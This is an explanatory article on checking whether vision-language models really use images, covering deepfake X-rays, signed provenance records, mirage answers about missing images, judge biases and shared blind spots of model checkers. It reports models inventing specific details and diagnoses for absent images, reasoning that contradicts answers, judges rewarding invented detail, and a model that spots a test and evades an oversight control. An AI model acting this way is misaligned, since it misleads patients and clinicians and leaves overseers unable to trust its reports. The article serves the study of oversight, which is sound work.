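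RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them AI-generated. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of one set without knowing that it included images made with ChatGPT. When the experimenters then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only seven of the 17 mentioned AI-generated images, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Once they knew, they distinguished real images from fake ones with 75% accuracy on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. Radiologists with more years of experience did no better. Four vision-language models scored between 57% and 85% on the same images, and even GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, missed some of them.

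Fakes based on a real X-ray are harder to spot. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two newer image generators to produce X-rays showing diseases such as pneumonia. Four radiologists recognised 56.1% of the fakes made from a written description alone, but only 34.0% of those made from a description and a healthy person's X-ray. They correctly accepted 92.4% of the real X-rays, so they were not simply guessing, but they tended to judge images to be real. They did better when they could compare a fake they had missed with a real X-ray of the disease. A debate could allow such comparisons, but a radiologist who does not suspect a fake has no reason to ask for a comparison.

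Readers do similarly or worse at spotting fakes among other types of scan. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists flagged 19.3% of synthetic MRI images and 16.7% of real ones as fake. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, four readers did no better than chance at telling synthetic bone scans from real ones.

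### What a signed record proves

Signed provenance records let people check an image without relying on how it looks. RSNA reports a recommendation that hospitals use invisible watermarks and attach a cryptographic signature, linked to the technologist, at the moment of capture. For photographs and video, the best-known open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. A C2PA record can identify the device or program that produced a file and list later edits. It includes a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters a pixel. The device or program signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature using the matching public certificate.

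A successful check means that the holder of the key signed this record and that neither it nor the image has changed since, but not that the record is true. For example, a camera pointed at a forged X-ray on a screen will correctly sign its photograph of the forgery. A hospital that required signatures would catch an intruder who slipped a fake scan into its archive without the key, but not one who controlled the scanner or had stolen the key. A missing record is weak evidence of forgery, because many genuine images never had one and some software removes records.

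Cropping complicates the check because the hash in the original record covers the whole image and will not match a piece of it. A trusted program would have to verify the full scan, cut the crop, and sign a new record of the crop's source and coordinates. The judge could then trace the crop back to the scanner that produced the image.

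## Whether the cited region is the reason for the answer

A signature can prove that a crop came from a particular scan, but the model may have reached its answer without using that region and cropped it afterward. Faithfulness means that the evidence a model cites is what produced its answer. It matters less when the judge can verify the claim from the crop, because the crop then supports the claim however the model reached it. A lay judge who can't interpret an X-ray has to trust the model's skill, and the crop is a reason for that trust only if the model used it to reach its answer.

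### Relevance, support and cause

A marked region can be relevant to a claim without supporting it, and it can support the claim without having caused the answer. Researchers check relevance by measuring how much the model's box overlaps an expert's outline. To check support, *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) gives a judge model only the cropped regions and has it judge whether they back up every part of the answer. To check cause, researchers delete or alter the region and see whether the answer changes.

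Suppose a model reports a pneumothorax on a chest X-ray and boxes the top of the right lung. An expert has drawn a box of 100 by 100 pixels there, and the model's box is the same size but 20 pixels to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels out of the 12,000 they cover together, an overlap of 0.67, which is better than two radiologists typically managed in PadChest-GR. A radiologist who sees only the crop agrees that it shows a pneumothorax. But the patient also has a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the air out. The experimenters edit the X-ray and ask the model again:

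| Version of the X-ray | Model's probability of pneumothorax |
|---|---|
| Original | 94% |
| Boxed area replaced with healthy lung | 93% |
| Drain removed | 20% |

The box passes the tests for relevance and support but fails the test for cause. The model has learned to recognise the treatment, so it would probably miss the condition in patients who haven't been treated yet.

Deletion tests can mislead. A black rectangle on a lung is unlike anything in the training data and may change the answer for that reason alone, so experimenters should also alter an equal area elsewhere in the image. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the deleted region. If an X-ray shows two nodules, the model may use both and still report a nodule when one is removed.

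In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) ran such controls on pictures that contradict expectations, like a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They measured how strongly eleven open models preferred the answer shown in the picture to the expected one. Blurring the unexpected object cut the odds of the picture's answer by roughly 45% to 85%, depending on the model, while removing the colour from an equal area elsewhere had little effect. They also tested three recent commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which gave the picture's answer 83% to 91% of the time when shown only a crop of the object, but 30% to 51% of the time when shown only a random crop of the same size. Current models can therefore base an answer on the right object, but these results don't show that they always do.

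*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to written explanations. It alters part of an image and checks whether the model's explanation mentions the evidence that changed its answer.

### How a heatmap is made

Heatmaps are an older attempt to show which parts of an image influenced an answer. Grad-CAM, one of the best-known methods, was designed for convolutional networks, which scan an image for learned patterns. The last scanning layer produces a stack of coarse grids. Each grid, Aᵏ, records how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM takes the network's score y for an answer such as "pneumothorax" and computes how much y would change if each grid value rose slightly. Averaging these gradients over a grid gives the pattern's weight:

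wₖ = average over positions i, j of ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The heatmap is then the weighted sum of the grids, with negative values set to zero:

Hᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

For example, suppose two patterns have weights 2 and −1. Where their strengths are 3 and 1, the heatmap value is 5. Where they are 0 and 4, the sum is −4, so the map shows nothing there. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

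The gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, which may differ from the effect of removing a whole region. The grid is also coarse, so a small nodule may fall within a single cell. Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *PROVE* that a single map cannot show whether the object is in the picture, because it must highlight something even when the object is absent. Their alternative estimates the evidence for and against the object in each patch, so an absent object leaves little evidence anywhere.

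Two earlier studies had made researchers cautious about heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. Some methods still produced similar maps, so those maps could not have explained what the network had learned. Grad-CAM passed this test, but a variant called Guided Grad-CAM did not. Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, found that heatmaps located disease less accurately than radiologists did. A poor result on this test of relevance could mean that the map misrepresents what the network used, or that it correctly shows that the network used the wrong part of the X-ray.

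### Answering questions about missing images

The simplest test of whether a model uses an image is to take the image away. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mirage* without telling the models. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, each referring to an image they never supplied, and gave them to models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the time without mentioning the missing image or expressing doubt. When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

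The invented details were specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas license plate, BYR 3342. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing image, 200 times each: a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart tracing, a tissue slide and a photograph of a mole. It often answered "normal", but more of its answers in total named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma. These prompts falsely stated that an image was attached, as software might when an upload fails.

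Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six standard benchmarks, again without notice. They define a model's mirage score as

accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

Without the images, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This percentage, called the mirage score, ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones. Lucky guesses explain part of it. One of the medical benchmarks has yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 75% with images would be expected to score 50% by guessing at random without them, which gives a mirage score of 67%.

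The same researchers trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every commercial model they compared it with, and it beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The model could not have diagnosed anyone, since it had learned how the wording of the questions and options gave away the answers. It could also write plausible explanations that referred to the X-rays.

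Benchmark designers often look for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model, using GPT-5.1. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when they told it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU questions, it did better without the notice in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in five. They suggest that a model that behaves as if it has an image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. The notice may also simply make the model more cautious. In either case, telling a model to guess underestimates how many questions it can answer without the image.

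Their remedy, B-Clean, tests several models without the images and without telling them that the images are missing. It removes every question that any of the models answered correctly, then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. It removed about three quarters of the questions from each benchmark. The first column of figures below is based on the number of questions each model answered correctly without images.

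| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
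| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

In these figures, Gemini 3 Pro gained more accuracy from the images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM than it had scored without them. This contradicts Asadi and colleagues' statement that every model's accuracy without images exceeded its gain from them. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the three models with images and the lowest without them.

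B-Clean also discards many questions that a model got right by chance. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one of them will be right 58% of the time. The remaining questions are unusually hard for a model that ignores the image, because all three models got them wrong without it. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

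### Why training allows it, and what it looks like inside

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to the way developers train these models. Standard training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best possible model that ignores V does worse than the best model that uses it by exactly

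I(A; V | Q)

which is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the wording nearly gives the answer away, this is close to zero, and training hardly distinguishes the two models. Training sets also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing teaches a model to point out that an image is missing.

Mirages may also occur when an image is present, but they are hard to detect from the answer alone. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the activations of two open models (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input). They labelled a response a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and grounded if the model responded, without the image, that it could not answer. To limit the influence of wording, they paired responses to reworded versions of the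 same question about the same image.

Simple classifiers given the activations at one layer distinguished the two kinds with 57% to 75% accuracy on these pairs, compared with 45% to 67% for a classifier given only the words of the responses. Accuracy rose to between 71% and 97% when the classifiers were given the difference between the activations with and without the image. This higher accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the labels depend on what the model wrote without the image, so the activations without the image may reveal the label directly.

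The labels are also only a proxy, because a model can study an image and still give the answer it would have guessed without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the question's wording alone, and in the other it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. Cleaning up the questions would help only with the first. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not alter the model's activations to see whether its answers changed.

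### Models that reason with boxes

Some developers now train models to describe the image step by step, often with bounding boxes, before they answer. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) scores such reasoning by its step grounding rate, which is the share of each step's visual claims that fit the images, averaged over the steps. Object detectors and similar software check the claims. If a step mentions three objects and the software finds two of them, the step scores 0.67.

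One study tested eight models on video questions, indoor navigation and household tasks. GPT-4o had the highest rates, from 63.7% to 71.8%. Models with higher rates also kept more of their accuracy on unfamiliar material (a correlation of 0.83), and the pattern held among five models of similar size. But eight models is a small sample. The rate also measures support rather than cause, since a model could settle on an answer first and then describe the scene accurately.

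Training can also make the written reasoning worse while the answers improve. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained a model on spatial questions with GRPO, which samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one case, the model concluded "lamp" in its reasoning but gave "box" as its final answer.

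Their alternative still maximises the score for correct, properly formatted answers, but subject to three constraints:

- average consistency between reasoning and answer ≥ 0.95
- average share of accurate visual statements ≥ 0.95
- average match between the model's boxes and the correct boxes ≥ 0.7

Judge models score the first two, and a formula for overlap scores the third. Each constraint k has a weight λₖ, which changes after every batch of training examples:

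λₖ ← λₖ + η(τₖ − cₖ)

Here τₖ is the required score, cₖ is the score on that batch, and η sets the size of the change. The weight grows while the model scores below τₖ and shrinks once it reaches τₖ, within fixed limits. The first two constraints count only correct answers, because otherwise the model could satisfy them by reasoning carefully to wrong answers.

| | Ordinary GRPO | Faithful GRPO |
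|---|---|---|
| Reasoning contradicts the answer | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Visual statements judged accurate | 72.7% | 86.0% |
| Correct answers | 65.2% | 67.2% |

GPT-5.4, which was not the judge used in training, scored the first two rows, so the improvement isn't limited to the training judge's scores. But the original model had already scored 64.2% when answering without written reasoning. The constraints make the reasoning more accurate and consistent, but this doesn't show that the answer depends on the reasoning.

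### Whether the crops change the answer

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether six open models that can zoom in on parts of a picture use those crops to reach their answers. In one condition, they replaced the crops a model requested with random ones of the same shape. On V\*, a set of questions about small details in large photographs, DeepEyes scored 83.3% with its own crops, 83.3% with no crops and 83.8% with random ones.

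They also measured the effect of individual crops. Let g be the probability a model gives to the right option minus the probability it gives to the most likely wrong one. The visual evidence gain is

VEG = g after the real crop − g after a random crop

Without a comparison with random crops, we can't tell how much of a gain comes from what the crop shows. For DeepEyes, real crops raised g by an average of 0.412 and random crops raised it by 0.359, so what the crops showed contributed only 0.053.

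Wang and colleagues then sorted each model's attempts on V\* into four groups.

| Model | Crops used well | Crops informative, but poorly planned | Crops added nothing | No crop requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3 | 45.0% | 9.9% | 34.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24.1% | 4.2% | 58.6% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.9% | 3.1% | 70.7% | 5.2% |
| DeepEyes | 7.9% | 0.0% | 72.8% | 19.4% |

In some of the "added nothing" attempts, the model's confidence was already near its maximum before it zoomed in, so a crop could hardly have raised it, but the wrong crop could still have lowered it. When every crop was random, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 30.4%. The model often detected that a crop did not match its request and requested another, and 59.2% of its attempts ran out of requests. This explains part of the fall, but accuracy stayed well below normal even when the experimenters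 made models answer at the request limit. Qwen3-VL-8B therefore does respond to its crops, although most of them do not improve its answers.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, checked what models wrote about their image crops. When given crops that did not contain the object in question, DeepEyes reported seeing it 98.8% of the time. CodeV denied seeing the object in 87.9% of the crops that did contain it, even though its developers had rewarded it for zooming in on the right region. Training a model to mark relevant regions therefore does not ensure that it uses them.

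Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training to see how this develops. Its accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its false reports of seeing the object rose from 51.7% to 100%. They suspect that the training questions had become too easy. Once a model can answer from the whole picture, it earns the same reward whether or not it reads the crop. Their remedy is to keep only questions for which

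accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy with the whole picture alone ≥ δ

and to repeat the selection as the model improves. Together with a reward for not zooming unnecessarily, this produced a model that correctly reported whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time. Its accuracy on V\* was 90.1%, compared with 78.5% for the model they started from. *VisualNeedle* (2026) also suggests that difficulty matters. On its questions about crowded scenes, replacing the requested crops with black, blurred or random ones removed much of the benefit of zooming.

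### Controls for an oversight protocol

A fluent account of an image is not evidence that the model used the image. The problem is most serious for a blind judge, who has only the account, but boxes and crops don't solve it either. An oversight protocol should include controls in which a trusted program changes the image and asks the model the same question again without warning it.

A model can pass the easiest control, a blank image, and still be unreliable. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline to answer when given a blank image, an image from another field, or a different image of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. Across ten base models, the share of these inputs that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones involved images of the same kind. The training also made models decline some valid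 images. One model declined between 3.5% and 25% of them across four training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

The model with the chest drain would pass all three controls. It needs the X-ray to find the drain, and its answer would change with another patient's X-ray. To expose it, someone must edit the right part of the image, and a lay judge wouldn't know which part to choose, but an opponent in a debate could. Bob says that Alice's answer depends on the drain, and the program removes the drain and asks Alice again. The program must also make a similar edit elsewhere, to check whether Alice is just reacting to signs of editing. A capable model that recognised the edited X-ray as a test could still give the answer it would have given if it had relied on the lung.

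## Vision models as checkers

Nobody could run such controls by hand on the millions of answers a model produces during training, so developers automate the checking. *ASTERISM* (2026) describes two kinds of training signal that recent vision-language models often combine. When a question has a known answer, a simple rule compares the model's final answer with it. The other signal comes from a preference model, which receives an image, a question and one or more candidate answers, and returns a score or picks the better answer.

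A rule that checks only the final answer does not check whether the model used the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained models this way with the images removed, then tested them with the images restored. On benchmarks, models with 3 billion parameters still made about half of the usual improvement, and those with 7 billion made nearly four fifths. On a task that required finding a target in a crowded scene, training on grey canvases produced almost no improvement, so rules can work when the question cannot be answered without the image. But no rule can mark an open-ended description of a photograph or a scan, so training on such descriptions depends on what the judge model detects.

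### Judges that prefer the fuller answer

In an example from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues show a model a photograph of a park and have it judge two answers to the question of the park's name. One answer is that the name isn't visible. The other is an invented name, with the claim that it is inscribed on a bench. The model picks the invented name, although it replies that the picture doesn't show the name when asked the question directly.

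They tested judges on two collections of paired answers, with human preferences as the standard. Taking the image away made little difference. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.5% on one collection and from 61.1% to 57.9% on the other. To find out what the judges were relying on, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide, from the text alone, which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning that it went further beyond a minimal reply. Its choices matched people's on more than 90% of a sample. They then defined

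informativeness bias = accuracy when the fuller answer is better − accuracy when it is worse

GPT-4o chose correctly 85.3% of the time when the fuller answer was better, but only 26.3% of the time when it was worse, well below the 50% expected from chance. The difference is a bias of 59 points. The problem is hard to see in ordinary scores because the fuller answer is better in about two thirds of the pairs. When there were equal numbers of each kind of pair, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. A preference for long answers explains only part of the bias, because GPT-4o's was still 44.6 points after the experimenters padded the shorter answers without adding information.

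Their remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct the candidate answers before choosing between them. The judge rewrites each answer to fit the image, for example by changing "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and noting that the exact model can't be confirmed. It then merges the corrected answers into one reference and compares the original answers with it. A simpler method has the judge write its own answer and use that as the reference. This made GPT-4o a slightly worse judge overall, because GPT-4o then rejected true details that its own answer had left out.

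| Judge, before → after BIRCH | Fuller answer is better | Fuller answer is worse | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% → 90.1% | 26.3% → 45.3% | 66.5% → 75.8% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2% → 86.6% | 29.3% → 50.7% | 65.3% → 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% → 83.4% | 39.3% → 52.0% | 66.9% → 73.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% → 82.9% | 33.3% → 46.2% | 65.4% → 71.2% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% → 71.9% | 39.1% → 44.4% | 59.2% → 63.1% |

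BIRCH lowered the bias by up to 17 points and raised accuracy by up to 9.8, but took about twice the computing time. Even with these gains, none of these judges does much better than chance when the fuller answer is worse. Training a model with this kind of judge would probably make such cases more common, since the model would be rewarded for adding details whether or not they are true. BIRCH also depends on the judge reading the image correctly. In one failure, the judge left "5.2 million" uncorrected when the right figure was 5,200 million.

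Asking a judge for its reasons may not make it use the image. Park, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SCALE*, found that removing the picture rarely changed models' moral ratings of actions, even when the reasons they gave seemed to depend on it. But *MJ1* (2026) reports that making a judge tie its reasoning to the image in a fixed format improves its accuracy, even without training.

### Checking the premises first

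A low score for a line of reasoning may mean that the model misread the image or that it reasoned badly from what it saw. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two. They use a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution instead of only the answer, and work mainly on mathematical problems with diagrams and tables. In their opening example, an earlier model of this kind rewards a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that is not in the picture.

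Their method asks the solver to state, beside each step, the visual fact that the step depends on, such as "the radius is 2", or to write "null" if there is none. A separate model reads the image once, without seeing the solution, and lists measurements, relations and how the parts fit together. A matching function then gives each of the solver's M claims a support score pⱼ between 0 and 1, and combines them into a reliability score for the whole solution:

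r = exp( (1/M) Σ log(ε + pⱼ) )

This is a geometric mean, with a small constant ε to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If three claims have support of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, r is about 0.20, whereas their ordinary average would be 0.60. One misread measurement can ruin a solution, and the formula reflects that. Every step starts with a score between −1 and 1 from a judge model. Steps that don't depend on the image keep it. For the others, the program multiplies the score by

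α(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r − τ)))

which is close to 0 when r is well below the threshold τ and close to 1 when r is well above it. The constant β sets how sharp the change is.

On a benchmark of labelled solution steps, the full system scored 67.5 on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect steps. The earlier model, VisualPRM, scored 62.0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.1 with no help. Removing the extracted facts lowered the full system's score to 62.1, and shuffling them so that the relations were wrong lowered it more, to 59.8.

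The improvement in these results probably comes from letting the judge read the list of facts. Multiplying by α cannot explain it, because a step counts as correct if its score is above zero, and multiplying by a positive number never changes the sign. The multiplier can matter when a program ranks whole solutions. Using the new system to choose the best of eight solutions raised the accuracy of three solvers by 8.8 to 9.8 points over a single attempt, compared with 6.3 to 8.9 for VisualPRM. For the smallest solver, the two systems were almost level, at 41.7% and 41.4%.

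The multiplier also shrinks negative scores. If α is 0.1, a step that the judge rightly scored −0.8 ends up at −0.08, so a false premise can soften the penalty for a bad step. A more serious weakness for oversight is that the solver writes its own list of premises. If it writes "null" beside a step that does depend on the image, the reliability score is not applied to that step. Wang and colleagues suggest an outside auditor to catch such omissions, and an opponent in a debate would also have a reason to look for them. The method also needs facts that fit in a list, such as the radius of a cylinder, and a judgment about the edge of a shadow on an X-ray may not fit.

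### Training checkers on deliberate mistakes

Developers can produce practice material for a checker by spoiling correct captions. Huang, Du and Snoek (2026), in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, have one small model play three roles. Given a picture of four divers and an accurate caption, the mutator changes one detail, so that the caption mentions five. The verifier judges whether the caption fits the picture and explains why. The repairer uses the explanation to correct the caption, and the verifier judges the result. The rewards are

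mutator: 1.0 × [altered caption accepted] + 0.5 × [repaired caption rejected] − 0.3 × size of edit

repairer: 0.8 × [repaired caption accepted] + 0.7 × [verdict changed] − 0.3 × amount rewritten

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

Neither formula directly rewards a correct verdict. The verifier changes only because all three roles share the same parameters, and the roles could drift into agreeing on the same mistakes. During training, the rate at which the verifier passed repaired captions rose from 36% to 63%, which could just mean that it had become more lenient. Huang and colleagues therefore tested it on outside labels, where its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 83.6%. On four test sets covering objects, attributes and relations, its average score rose from 83.2% to 86.9%. Training on a larger model's judgments instead gave 86.3%, so self-play's main advantage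 is that it doesn't need a stronger judge.

The checker improves most on the kinds of mistake it was trained on. When the experimenters left one kind of alteration out of training, it improved about half as much on that kind. The checker's score on ViVerBench, a benchmark introduced with another visual verifier, fell from 55.2% to 53.1%. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) notes that a verifier rewarded only for its verdicts can also score well by guessing. Its verifier draws boxes because a rule can check a box more easily than a written explanation.

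Checkers can also clean up labels for training other models. Marsili and Gkixoari (2025), in *No Labels, No Problem*, start with an object detector that mistakes baseball caps for helmets. They lower its threshold so that it proposes too many boxes, then have a vision-language model remove bad ones in three steps. It looks at the whole image with the boxes drawn on it, checks each remaining box as a separate crop, and removes duplicates. On 100 samples that they checked by hand, the quality of the labels was 0.45 after the whole-image check, 0.50 after the crops and 0.75 after removing duplicates. They call this precision, but they calculate it as

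correct boxes / (correct boxes + false boxes + missed objects)

so ordinary precision, which ignores missed objects, would be at least as high. The crop check, the step most like a judge examining a debater's evidence, contributed only 0.05. Still, retraining the detector on the surviving boxes raised the whole system's accuracy on one counting test from 67.6% to 75.9%.

The same system uses a language model to check the plans that another language model, Qwen3-8B, writes for answering each question. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human marking on 87% of 100 outputs. Qwen3-8B agreed on 15% when it checked its own plans. Marsili and Gkioxari conclude that the method needs a strong checker. It therefore doesn't help when the model being supervised is the strongest one available.

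### Weak labels for a strong model

Weak-to-strong generalization is a way to study supervision by a checker that is worse than its student. A weak model labels examples, a stronger pretrained model learns from those labels, and experimenters see whether the student becomes more accurate than its teacher. They usually report the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak teacher)

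Zero means that the student only matches its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) included an early test on images. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, labelled 40,000 ImageNet photographs. The students trained on these labels were DINO networks, which had learned to represent images without any labels and had never been trained to classify them. The experimenters froze the networks and trained only a simple classifier on top. The students classified images more accurately than AlexNet.

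In a later ImageNet experiment, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the weak model was right 54.9% of the time, and the strong model was right 74.5% of the time when trained on true labels. Most training methods produced students with 66% to 69% accuracy, recovering 55% to 70% of the gap between the two models. One method left the student worse than its teacher, at 50.0%. Results also vary with the student. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) reports that the usual ways of fine-tuning CLIP often make it copy the weak model's mistakes and end up near the weak model's accuracy. In *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025), students trained to score video quality matched their teachers on familiar videos but clearly beat them on new ones.

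A student can beat its teacher only by disagreeing with it. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) repeated the AlexNet experiment and found that the student became more accurate as its predictions departed further from the weak labels. Disagreement helps if the teacher's mistakes look like noise to the student. For example, if a weak reader of chest X-rays misses half of all nodules at random, the student sees similar shadows labelled both ways and may still learn what a nodule looks like. If the reader instead misses every nodule behind the heart, the labels follow a simple rule that a capable student can learn perfectly, errors included. Detecting this requires true labels, which are also needed to calculate the share of the gap recovered.

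### Shared blind spots

A checker may miss the same things as the model it checks, because both use an encoder to turn images into numbers, often CLIP or something similar. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for pairs of visibly different pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically. The selected pairs had a similarity above 0.95 according to CLIP but below 0.6 according to a DINO network. A checker that uses only CLIP's output has little chance of telling such pictures apart. *SafetyPairs* (2025) provides evidence that this matters in practice. The more alike CLIP's encodings of two pictures were, the more often a model built on CLIP made mistakes when screening them for unsafe content.

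Other studies compare different models' mistakes directly. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) found that image classifiers with more features in common make more of the same mistakes. In *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation* (2023), the failures of classifiers of the same type typically overlapped by more than 80%, and the overlap across all 40 models was above 40%.

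*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 vision-language models from eight families. On a large set of everyday questions about photographs, the results of two models had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters. A weighted vote among all of them was right 86.7% of the time, only slightly more often than the best single model, at 86.3%.

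These correlations greatly reduce what a second model can add. If a model and its checker are each wrong on a share p of questions, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(checker wrong | model wrong) = p + ρ(1 − p)

With independent errors and p = 10%, the checker would fail on 10% of the model's mistakes. At a correlation of 0.53 it would fail on 58%, and at 0.67 on 70%. These figures are rough because some questions are ambiguous or have faulty reference answers, which raises the correlation even if the models share no visual weaknesses. A checker may also recognise a wrong answer to a question it couldn't have answered itself.

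Bugaud found that giving each family one vote did not help much overall. It raised accuracy from zero to 26% on the 2.5% of questions where the best model was right and the majority wrong. But it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the easy questions, which were nearly half of the total, and this cancelled the gain. More elaborate weighting improved the overall result by less than a point.

Models may also overrate answers from similar models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models used as judges give higher scores to models that make similar mistakes, and that student models gain more from a weaker teacher's labels when the two models' knowledge differs. The image-capable judges in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) all favoured their own answers. In nine of twelve pairings of Qwen models, the judge also favoured the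 other model's answers.

A checker with a different encoder should help with pictures that CLIP confuses, but it may not be enough, because a change that the encoder registers may not affect the model's answer. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and measured how much the models' answer probabilities changed. The probabilities hardly changed for 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark, and six models with several different encoders tended to be insensitive to the blur on the same questions (a rank correlation of 0.40). In 83 such cases, a simple classifier could tell from a model's own encoder, 72% to 79% of the time, whether the picture was blurred, yet the models' top answers changed in only 2% to 11% of cases.

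Many of those answers were still right, since a blurred object can remain recognisable or its surroundings can reveal what it is. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the questions where blurring mattered least and on none of those where it mattered most, but on another benchmark the pattern was reversed. Insensitivity to blurring alone is therefore a poor guide to which answers to distrust. To choose a checker, developers need images with trusted labels, so they can count how many of the supervised model's mistakes each candidate catches.

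## What radiologists do when the AI is wrong

People also make mistakes when they check an AI's work. The best measurements of this come from radiology, because hospitals already use software that marks suspicious places on scans, and biopsies or later scans often show which marks were right. A radiologist who reviews these marks is much like the judge in a consultancy, because nobody argues against the AI. But unlike the judges in most debate experiments, the radiologist can see the whole image and knows how to read it.

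### How experimenters plant errors

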